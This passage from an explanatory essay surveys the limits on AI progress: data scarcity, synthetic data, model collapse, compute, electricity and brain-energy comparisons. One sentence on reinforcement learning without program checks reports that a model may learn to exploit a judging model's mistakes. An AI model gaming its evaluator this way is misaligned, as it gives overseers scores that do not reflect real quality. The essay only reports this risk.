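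Hardware can explain differences in speed much better than differences in accuracy. It may be why predictive coding took 12 times as long as backpropagation on ImageNet. But the same arithmetic would give essentially the same answers on any machine, so hardware cannot explain why direct feedback alignment scored 15% where backpropagation scored 68%.

Supporters of biological rules also say, with some justification, that researchers test them on network designs and tasks developed for backpropagation. Salvatori and Forasassi's looped network scored 93.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories, while a conventional predictive coding network of similar size scored 86.9%. But a looped network trained with exact gradients scored 91.8%, and on a larger set of pictures the two methods scored almost the same. Most of the improvement therefore came from the loop, which backpropagation-style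 training can also use.

The choice of test can also make a biological rule look better than it is. On artificial data, Chen's local method beat backpropagation by a wider margin as the number of categories grew. On real photographs, it lost by 2.4 points with 10 categories and by 5.9 points with 100.

Analogue hardware is the best remaining argument for the biological rules. A circuit that settles into a low-energy state could carry out step 3 of predictive coding physically, while a graphics chip has to simulate the settling step by step. So far, researchers have built only very small circuits that learn this way, and Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether predictive coding networks would run efficiently on such hardware. The successful Loihi 2 speech networks were trained on graphics chips and then moved to Loihi 2. Showing that the hardware had been the obstacle would require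 training a large network on a brain-like chip, matching the accuracy of backpropagation and using less total energy than a graphics chip running at its most efficient batch size.

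## Whether AI is running out of training data

Copying biological mechanisms has not given language models anything like a child's ability to learn from few words, so developers still depend on a supply of text that grows slowly. David Cahn is a partner at Sequoia Capital, an investor in Flapping Airplanes. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, he writes, "There is only one Internet, and we've run out of it," and adds that data, not computing power, now limits scaling. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly called data the fossil fuel of AI in December 2024.

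### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). They started from the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that would be about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each of these inputs, they got a median of 510 trillion. They also estimated several other stocks of data, counting each image or second of video as about 30 tokens.

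| Source | Trillions of tokens | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Pages that search engines index | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images | 300 | no range |
| Video | 1,350 | no range |

Much of the web is spam, duplicates or text too poor to help a model. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use 10 to 40% of it after removing duplicates, and that training on this text several times would be equivalent to having three to five times as much. Their main estimate is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This is roughly a fifth of the web's 510 trillion tokens, counted three times, so the amount of distinct, good text is closer to 100 trillion.

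To predict when developers would use all of this, they combined the past growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year, with a forecast of computing power. At 20 tokens per parameter, training with C FLOP takes

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

tokens. The stock would be enough for a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. They expected developers to reach that level in 2028, and gave an 80% chance that the stock would be fully used at some point between 2026 and 2032. Companies that train on more tokens per parameter would get there sooner, by 2027 if they used five times as many.

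In 2022 the same group wrongly predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. They had counted only about 10 trillion tokens, half from the web and half from sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than those curated collections, which raised the estimate of usable text fivefold. Allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five.

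Published training sets have grown unevenly since then. In 2024 Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens. In 2025 it trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion, and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion. In 2026 DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion. If training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year from Qwen2.5's 18 trillion, they would have reached about 104 trillion by then. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the companies with the strongest closed models do not publish their totals. The published counts can also include repeated and machine-written text.

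Cahn's claim is therefore too strong if it refers to all usable text, since 33 trillion tokens is about a third of the distinct text in Epoch's central estimate. It may be nearly right about the best text, because developers have had years to collect books, papers and reference works. A more accurate claim is that text cannot keep growing as fast as computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computation spent on pre-training (a language model's main training on text) quadruples each year. After four years at those rates, developers would have 256 times the computation and 13% more text.

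Buying or collecting more human writing would help only a little. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens outside the public web, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using this text would also violate its writers' privacy. Paying ten million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

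### Reading the same text again

The simplest response is to train on the same text more than once. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained several hundred models on repeated data and fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeats were worth:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first reading, and R* is a constant of about 15 that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Four readings (three repeats) are worth about 3.7 times as much as one, so almost nothing is lost. Forty readings are worth only about 15 times as much as one, and more readings can't raise that above about 16 times.

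A larger-scale comparison supports the first part of this result. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one 3-billion-parameter model on 400 billion distinct tokens and another on 200 billion tokens, each used twice. Across six tests, the first model answered an average of 53.65% of questions correctly and the second 53.57%.

The formula implies that repeating the training data never makes a model worse, which is wrong when the data is repeated many times. When Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens, its loss on new text fell at first, then rose with further repetition. The model had begun to overfit, which means learning details of its training text that do not carry over to other text. Muennighoff's team had noticed this problem and left out most such runs when fitting the formula.

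### Plentiful computation and a fixed amount of text

Larger models did not solve the problem by themselves. With the usual settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse on those 200 million tokens than one of 600 million. Kim and colleagues then increased the weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step so that the network cannot easily rely on large values to memorise its data. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the standard one. With it, bigger models were always better, and their loss followed

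$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

where N is the number of parameters in billions.

This is close to a small-scale test of whether the brain's size explains how little language it needs. The 200 million tokens are about 160 million words, somewhat more than a child hears by age 12. At 1.4 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss only 0.04 above that of an infinitely large model. Performance therefore levels off early as models grow, and in this setting at least, size alone cannot make up for a lack of text.

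Combining several models worked better than enlarging one. The team trained copies of a 300-million-parameter model from different random starts and averaged their predictions. Each copy picks up somewhat different patterns from the same text. Three copies together achieved a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. With many copies and better settings, the limit fell to 3.27, and enlarging each copy lowered it further. The team estimates that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match this final limit, even with unlimited computation.

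An ensemble takes a lot of computing power to run, since every copy has to process every token. The team therefore trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. They also tried a related method on models that had completed their main training and were being trained further on mathematical text. An ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than a single model trained on all 73 billion.

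The main experiments used about a hundred-thousandth as much text as a frontier model. Kim and colleagues predict that the fivefold saving will persist with more text, but they are extrapolating from their curves. Even if they are right, the saving would close only a small part of the gap between language models and children.

### New documents from old ones

Ordinary training treats each document separately, although many documents on the web concern the same idea. Yang and colleagues tried to get more out of a fixed collection by using those connections:

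1. **Pair.** Software finds documents on similar subjects, such as a research paper and a program that implements it.
2. **Learn to rewrite.** A language model already trained on the collection learns to produce one document of a pair when given the other.
3. **Generate.** The model receives documents from the whole collection and writes new ones, which the team mixes with the originals to train a fresh model.

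One original text was a personal guide to coffee houses in San Diego. The model used it to write an essay on espresso machines and a comparison of the city's coffee with New York's. The team compared this method with training on the real text 20 times, and with training on far more real text. The table gives the average score on six sets of questions for models with 3 billion parameters.

| Training data | 10 billion real tokens available | 50 billion real tokens available |
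|---|---|---|
| Real text read 20 times | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Real text plus synthetic documents | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| Far more real text | 53.2% | 57.1% |

The gain from synthetic documents was 42% as large as the gain from extra real text in the smaller experiment and about 48% as large in the larger one. A later version of *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* adds a model with 6 billion parameters and reports up to 60%. In the smaller experiment, the comparison model given extra real text had 20 times as much distinct text as the others. The team did not have enough text to keep that ratio in the larger experiment, so the comparison model there trained on 482 billion tokens about twice. That is less than ten times the 50 billion tokens available to the other models.

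A language model used as a fact-checker found errors in 15% of the synthetic documents from the smaller experiment and 9% of those from the larger, compared with 2% of real documents. The synthetic documents still helped, probably because they presented the same ideas in different ways. The team compared models trained on the same number of tokens, which leaves out the computation used to pair documents and write new ones.

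### Practice on patterns without words

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, went further and used data with no language in it. A cellular automaton, such as Conway's Game of Life, is a grid of cells that all change together, each according to the state of its neighbours. Lee's team used grids of 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states, and a small neural network with random weights set the rule. Every sequence had a new rule, so a model could predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones. The team discarded sequences that a standard file-compression program could shrink to half their size or less, because these were too simple.

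Models with up to 3 billion parameters trained on 164 million tokens of patterns generated by automata before their normal training on web pages, mathematics or code. They matched the final perplexity of models without this first step 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, and their own final perplexity was 4 to 6% lower. At 1.6 times the speed, a model needs about 38% less text to reach the same perplexity. Training first on the automata also worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

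The benefit came mostly through the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that relate each token to earlier ones. This suggests that some of what a model learns from text is a general skill of tracking patterns, which a developer can teach without text. The effect on reasoning was smaller. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. A model cannot learn word meanings or historical facts from automata, so they can replace only part of its training text.

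### Data from problems that a program can check

Reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as calculations, formal proofs or code with tests, changes the question, because the model's own attempts become its training data. Training makes the successful attempts more likely. A common method scores attempt i by comparing it with the others on the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

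Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the average of r over all the attempts, and s is its standard deviation. If four of 16 attempts succeed, each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58, and training adjusts the parameters in proportion to these scores. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from them because their results don't differ.

With enough computing power, a model can make any number of attempts at a problem, but developers may still run short of useful problems. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will include a success, so most of the computation used on that problem is wasted. As models improve, developers need harder problems whose answers can still be checked reliably. They can generate many of these automatically in mathematics and games. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example,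 learned from synthetic geometry problems without human examples.

It is less clear how much reinforcement learning can add to what a language model has already learned from text. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. The further-trained versions did better mainly when the models had only a few attempts at each problem. With hundreds of attempts, the original models solved at least as many problems. This suggests that the extra training made existing abilities more reliable instead of creating new ones. This is not a general limit of reinforcement learning, since AlphaZero developed its skill starting from random play. But a language model has to produce a good answer before training can reinforce it, so what it learned from text still matters.

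Many valuable tasks have no such check. No program can quickly tell whether a business plan, a legal strategy or a new research direction is good. Developers can ask people or another model to judge, but people are slow, and the model being trained may learn to exploit the other model's mistakes. METR's latest results fit this pattern, with rapid gains mainly on checkable tasks.

Long projects also yield little information for the time they take. A year of running a company produces one outcome, and nobody can rerun the year to see what a different decision would have done. Developers can break a project into shorter tasks with their own tests, but passing all the tests does not guarantee that the project was worth doing.

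In robotics, success is often easy to recognise, but it is hard to get enough attempts. A robot that takes 30 seconds to try picking up an object can make at most 2,880 attempts a day, and somebody has to put the objects back and repair the robot. A simulator can run thousands of attempts in parallel, which has worked well for teaching robots to walk. Simulation works less well for handling cloth, food or cables, where small errors in the simulated physics lead the robot to learn movements that fail in the real world.

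### When training on a model's output makes it worse

Machine-written text could also damage the supply of training data. According to Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, close to the amount of good text in Common Crawl. Some of that output ends up on the web, where developers collect it to train new models.

In a 2024 *Nature* article, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that language models can degrade when they are trained on the output of earlier models, an effect they called model collapse. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, trained the next one on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

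Rare things disappear first. If a fact has a probability p of appearing in each document a model writes, the chance that it is missing from n documents is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

A fact that appears on average once in 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000. If it is missing, a model trained only on that sample cannot learn it, and neither can later models trained only on that model's output. Over many generations, the text becomes more uniform and the models' errors accumulate.

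The collapse depends on throwing the original data away. When Shumailov's team kept 10% of the real text in every generation, the model got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) then studied what happens if each generation's output is added to all the earlier data. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times the initial value after ten. If the data accumulate, the error is at most

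$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{g^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the initial value after g generations, because each new batch is a smaller share of the whole. Small language models behaved similarly in their experiments.

Developers are closer to the second case, because they keep archives of text written before chatbots. They also filter what they collect, and people tend to publish the machine-written text they find useful, which removes some of the worst output. In mathematics and programming, a checker can reject wrong answers, so training a model on its own correct answers adds information it did not reliably have.

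Collapse can also have a weaker meaning, that adding data stops improving a model. In a theoretical analysis, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that this can happen if even 1% of the training set is poor synthetic data and the added data has the same mixture. The model would not be ruined, but the web would become less useful for training as it grows. Yang and colleagues' method avoids the worst conditions for collapse because it uses only one generation of synthetic text and keeps the real documents in the mixture. Their results do not show what would happen if each new model generated the training text for the next.

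### Where data is the limit now

The supply of general English text increasingly constrains AI training but does not yet prevent further scaling. By training on the usable web four times and adding some synthetic text, developers can probably keep increasing computation for several more years before further increases bring much smaller gains. They could then continue enlarging their models without adding data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that, with data fixed at 300 trillion tokens, this could improve models as much as ordinary scaling with up to 100 times more computation, after which improvement would level off. Languages with little writing online reached their data limit long ago, and models in those languages depend on what carries over from other languages.

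In mathematics and programming, computing power and the supply of hard, checkable problems matter more than the amount of text available. Data is already the main limit in robotics, long projects and work that depends on judgment. Many of the unfamiliar jobs that a general intelligence would have to learn involve long projects and judgment, so a learner that needed less data would help most with those jobs.

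Extra computation can replace some training text, but it takes a lot of computation to replace a little text. Training an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, each reading 200 million tokens 16 times, takes about 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is about 3,800 times as much as a single pass over the same text with a model of the size given by the scaling law, an increase that would take roughly six years if computation grew fourfold a year. Kim and colleagues estimate a fivefold saving in text at a limit that this ensemble does not reach. A developer with five times as much fresh text could train on all of it with about 27 times the computation of the single pass. Extra computation is far more effective where a program can check the answers, because each additional attempt can teach the model something that was not in its training text.

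## Whether computing power and electricity hold AI back

Developers who use more computation to make up for scarce training text need computing power to keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The supply of chips and electricity has grown more slowly.

Most of the other figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling* and *AI data centers*. The last two rows come from the International Energy Agency's report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

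| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation of frontier language models | 5-fold | since 2020 |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold | 2023 to 2026 |
| Computing capacity of the largest single site | 3.3-fold | since August 2024 |
| Computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| Power capacity of the largest single site | 2.3-fold | since mid-2024 |
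| Capital spending of the largest technology companies | 1.75-fold | 2026, expected |
| Electricity use of AI-focused data centres | 1.5-fold | 2025 |

Not all of these differences mean there is a shortage. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a site's computing capacity can grow faster than its power. Training runs can also grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, because each run uses only a small share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. By January 2026 the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Together they could do that much work in about 16 hours.

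Grok 4, still the largest known run, came out in July 2025. At fivefold growth, the record would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year later. Either growth has slowed or companies have kept larger runs secret. They do have the hardware. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, and in 100 days at 40% of their peak speed these could perform

$$7\times10^{5} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64\times10^{6} \approx 2.4\times10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}$$

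Training AI models competes with serving paying customers for the same chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

### The 2024 forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training computation could keep growing fourfold a year. That would lead to a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. To find out how much power it would take, Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,000 H100s and 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

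$$27\ \text{MW} \times \frac{5000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \approx 5.6\ \text{GW}$$

The study then estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest run, FLOP | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1.04 GW at the largest site |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | AI uses tens of GW worldwide |
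| Chips for one run | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | over 15 million in the whole world |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | largest published training sets near 40 trillion |
| Latency | no supply figure | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | no known run comes close |

Latency is the least familiar of these constraints. All the chips can work on one batch of text together, but they have to finish it and adjust the parameters before starting the next. A training run on 100 trillion tokens in batches of 60 million would need 1.7 million steps, which would take 96 days at five seconds each. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain point, increasing the batch size further adds little to what each step achieves. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of the latency limit is 6,000 times the computation used for Grok 4, so latency is not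 an immediate constraint.

The power capacity of AI data centres has grown faster than Epoch AI expected. Its 2024 estimate for the United States in 2030 was about 30 gigawatts. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, calculates that the current trend would lead to 100 gigawatts. The IEA expects much slower growth, with AI-focused data centres worldwide tripling their electricity use by 2030 to 465 terawatt-hours a year, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). That is an average of 53 gigawatts. American sites alone would use more than this if they had 100 gigawatts of capacity and used 60% of it.

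The supply of chips could also keep up. If the world's total grew 2.5-fold a year from 15 million H100 equivalents, it would approach 600 million by January 2030, and the 100 million that Epoch AI assumed for one training run would be about a sixth of that. If the total grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would reach about 76 million, too few for such a run.

The power capacity of the largest AI data center has been doubling every ten months, but the sites already under construction give a reason to doubt that this will continue. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the biggest of them, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, a little over twice New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts about 18 months earlier. To keep up the earlier pace, companies would have to start larger projects soon or train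 one model across several sites.

### Turbines, memory and money

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips, and by 2026 both were in short supply. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced chip packaging as bottlenecks. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data, to last until at least the end of 2027.

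Electricity is scarce mainly because grid connections and power plants take years to build, but it costs little compared with chips. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million in total and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $25 million to $62 million at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A company that can afford the chips can therefore pay extra to get power sooner, as xAI did with gas turbines when it opened a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days.

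Others are now trying the same thing, and orders for turbines rose by 70% in 2025. The IEA calculates that a site with its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to keep running when a turbine fails or the load jumps. It may be cheaper for data centres to shut down partly at peak times. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that if they cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% this way, the US grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts of demand.

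Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth in computing power should slow because larger data centres take longer to build. It projected that Meta's Hyperion site would be ready in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now projects 2028, so builders have offset some of the delay so far.

Money may be the firmer limit. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring annual spending to $6.6 trillion, around a twentieth of the world economy. Epoch AI's data showed five of these companies on course to start spending more than their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow, and Epoch AI's study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but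 lenders will eventually want evidence of profits.

*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on computing and data, forecasts that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. A gain that took six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers continued growth more likely, though it lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

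### Getting more from the same chips

Better algorithms can compensate for some of that slowdown. Multiplying the two effects gives effective computation, which grew much faster than Cotra's forecast assumed:

$$C_{effective} = C \times A$$

C is the actual number of operations, and A is how much more efficient training has become since some starting year. Estimates of A's growth rate vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. The last column shows how much computation it would take, one year later, to match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

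| Estimate of yearly progress | What it measures | FLOP needed a year later |
|---|---|---|
| about 3-fold | computation needed to predict text equally well | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| about 6-fold | computation needed to match a score across many benchmarks | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 16- to 60-fold | how quickly later models catch up with an earlier one | 1.7 × 10²⁴ to 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

The lowest figure comes from a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues analyzed language models from 2012 to 2023. The middle figure, from Epoch AI's later work on benchmarks, also counts improvements made after the main training, such as practice on reasoning problems. Aaron Scher published the highest estimates in December 2025. His method includes the benefit of learning from stronger models' output, which the company building the strongest model cannot use in the same way. His estimates are therefore much more relevant to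 how soon others can copy a capability than to how fast the best models improve.

Ho's figures implied that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT removed individual improvements from small models and measured the effect. Those improvements, together with estimates for others they had not tested, explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grows with the amount of computation. Some algorithmic progress therefore depends on having more chips, and it would slow down if the supply of chips grew more slowly.

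The same finding suggests that researchers need large experiments to recognise a good idea. They already use most of their computing power for experiments and other development work. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs account for less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

Economists describe how far researchers could make up for missing chips with

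$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Y is the rate of research progress, K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and ρ measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other. Y, K and L all start at 1. Suppose AI researchers increase L tenfold while K stays fixed. With ρ = 0.5, progress becomes 4.3 times as fast. With ρ = −1, it becomes only 1.8 times as fast, and no increase in labour could more than double the original rate.

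In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used the spending of four AI companies to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. It could do so fairly easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. The rapid progress METR saw at Anthropic cannot settle the question, because Anthropic's computing budget was growing fourfold a year at the same time.

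### Dettmers's argument from physical limits

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for making large models run on less memory, thinks hardware will stop improving before machines reach general intelligence. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) argues from the fact that a computer has to bring numbers together before it can combine them. Smaller transistors make arithmetic faster and more energy-efficient, but moving data from a large memory still takes time and energy. He considers the transformer close to the best design for the trade-off between arithmetic and moving data, so he doubts that a new design would help much.

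Dettmers then argues that each equal step in ability takes a much larger increase in resources than the last. For years, improvements in chips made this harder to notice. He thinks graphics chips stopped improving much in performance per dollar around 2018, and that most gains since then came from one-time changes, such as lower precision. Going from 16 bits per number to 8 and then 4 can double the speed each time, but only two more halvings remain before a number has a single bit. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out by about 2027, and scaling to remain worthwhile for only another year or two.

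The 2026 shortage of memory fits his view of where the difficulty lies, but it is not a physical limit, and factories can relieve it. Dan Fu, who works on efficient AI software at the University of California, San Diego, replied that recent training runs used only about a fifth of their chips' theoretical speed, and that the models people were judging had been trained on older and smaller clusters than those under construction. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. That extra gain counts against the claim that hardware and software have little left to offer. But a year is too short to refute a prediction about limits, and models could keep improving for several years and still stop short of general intelligence.

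Dettmers also uses a stricter definition of general intelligence, one that includes physical work. Even if his doubts about robots are right, they don't rule out a machine that can do every cognitive job.

In an older comment, posted as tim_dettmers while he was a PhD student, Dettmers argued that silicon could never match the brain's density of computation because it would overheat. This is a strong argument about fitting a brain's worth of silicon into a skull, but a data centre can spread its chips out and cool them. Brower (2025), commenting on Dettmers's later post, agreed with another reader that the post had ignored analogue hardware, which might use far less energy.

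### How close the brain is to the limit

Landauer's minimum of kT ln 2 follows from what erasure does to a memory, which is to turn two possible states into one. That lowers the memory's entropy, a measure of its disorder, by k ln 2, so its surroundings have to gain at least that much, which they do as heat. The minimum applies to an ideal process that can be slow. To keep random heat from flipping the bit by mistake with probability ε, an ordinary switch needs an energy barrier of roughly

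$$E \approx kT \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

For one error in 10¹⁵ operations this is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 50 times Landauer's minimum.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and hardware, argued in 2022 that the brain is already near the practical limit for a conventional computer of its size. The brain uses 20 watts, and about 10¹⁴ spikes reach its synapses each second. That works out to 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per spike, more than a million times the energy of one reliable switch. Cannell explains the gap by arguing that each such event is equivalent to many switch operations, and that most of the brain's energy goes into sending signals along its fibres. He treats a wire as a chain of tiny steps, each requiring a minimum amount of energy.

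Critics with a background in physics objected that no law of nature requires this much energy. Light in an optical fibre carries data over kilometres using far less energy than the chain of steps would take. Cannell could reply that optical fibres are much too thick to connect a hundred trillion synapses inside a skull. His claim is more convincing for small, densely wired devices that work like neurons or today's chips than as a limit on every possible computer.

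The comparison with existing chips is also uncertain, because it depends on how much computation is needed to match the brain. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak and uses 1,700 watts, including cooling and the rest of the system. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain, which uses about 20 watts, is 85 times as efficient. If it takes 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, H100s would need 17 watts, slightly less than the brain. At the top of the range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, they would need 170 kilowatts.

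Cannell did not think energy would prevent general intelligence. He estimated that early systems might run 1,000 agents on 1,000 graphics chips, at about a kilowatt each, and considered missing knowledge the main obstacle. One critic pointed out that electricity for a machine using 1,000 times the brain's power would still cost less per hour than the minimum wage. Efficiency matters more for how many such machines people could run. At 20 kilowatts each, the world's entire power output, which Cannell put at under 5 terawatts, would support at most 250 million.

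### Five megawatt-hours for thirty years

A 20-watt brain uses remarkably little energy to reach adulthood:

$$20\ \text{W} \times 30 \times 8{,}766\ \text{h} \approx 5.3\ \text{MWh}$$

Colossus 2, xAI's site in Tennessee, has a capacity of 946 megawatts. At full capacity, it would use as much electricity in about 20 seconds as a human brain uses in 30 years. Training Grok 4 took as much electricity as 59,000 brains use in 30 years.

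A brain runs on 20 watts, but raising a person also takes energy for a body, food, a home and a school. Ostrovsky compares the energy used in Grok 4's final training run with what a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, or about 130 Americans over 30 years. This comparison makes AI look more efficient than it is, because it counts the energy people use for driving and heating as well as learning, and leaves out the many experiments before the final run.

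The bigger difference is that a company can copy a trained model, while every new person has to learn from the beginning. The electricity used to train Grok 4, divided among a million running copies, comes to 310 kilowatt-hours per copy, less than a brain uses in two years. However, the copies also need electricity to run, and companies replace their models much sooner than people retire.

### Energy per task

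Once a model is running, energy per request is a fairer comparison. Google measured a median of 0.24 watt-hours per text request to its Gemini model. The other figures are estimates by Ostrovsky and the IEA, and the last column is based on 100 watts for a person's whole body.

| Request | Energy | Time on 20 watts | Time on 100 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median text request to Gemini | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds | 9 seconds |
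| 100-word message to a free chatbot, with a share of development | 0.6 Wh | 1.8 minutes | 22 seconds |
| Standard request to an AI agent | 1.1 Wh | 3.3 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Agent request with reasoning | 50 Wh | 2.5 hours | 30 minutes |

A person who types 40 words a minute needs two and a half minutes for a 100-word answer, so a chatbot probably already writes short texts with less energy than a brain does. It is harder to compare longer jobs. The IEA's agent figures cover only the chips, and the allowances for other equipment and cooling that Epoch AI used for Grok 4 would raise the last row to about 120 watt-hours. Failed attempts use energy too. If an attempt takes energy E and succeeds with probability p, each success takes

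$$E_{task} = \frac{E}{p}$$

on average. At the 46% success rate that OpenAI's agents reached on research tasks of two to four hours, one such request per attempt would come to about 265 watt-hours, close to the 300 that a person's body uses in three hours. A research task probably takes an agent many requests, in which case the person uses much less. No company has published the total for a completed job, but 100 of these requests would need only about $2 worth of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.
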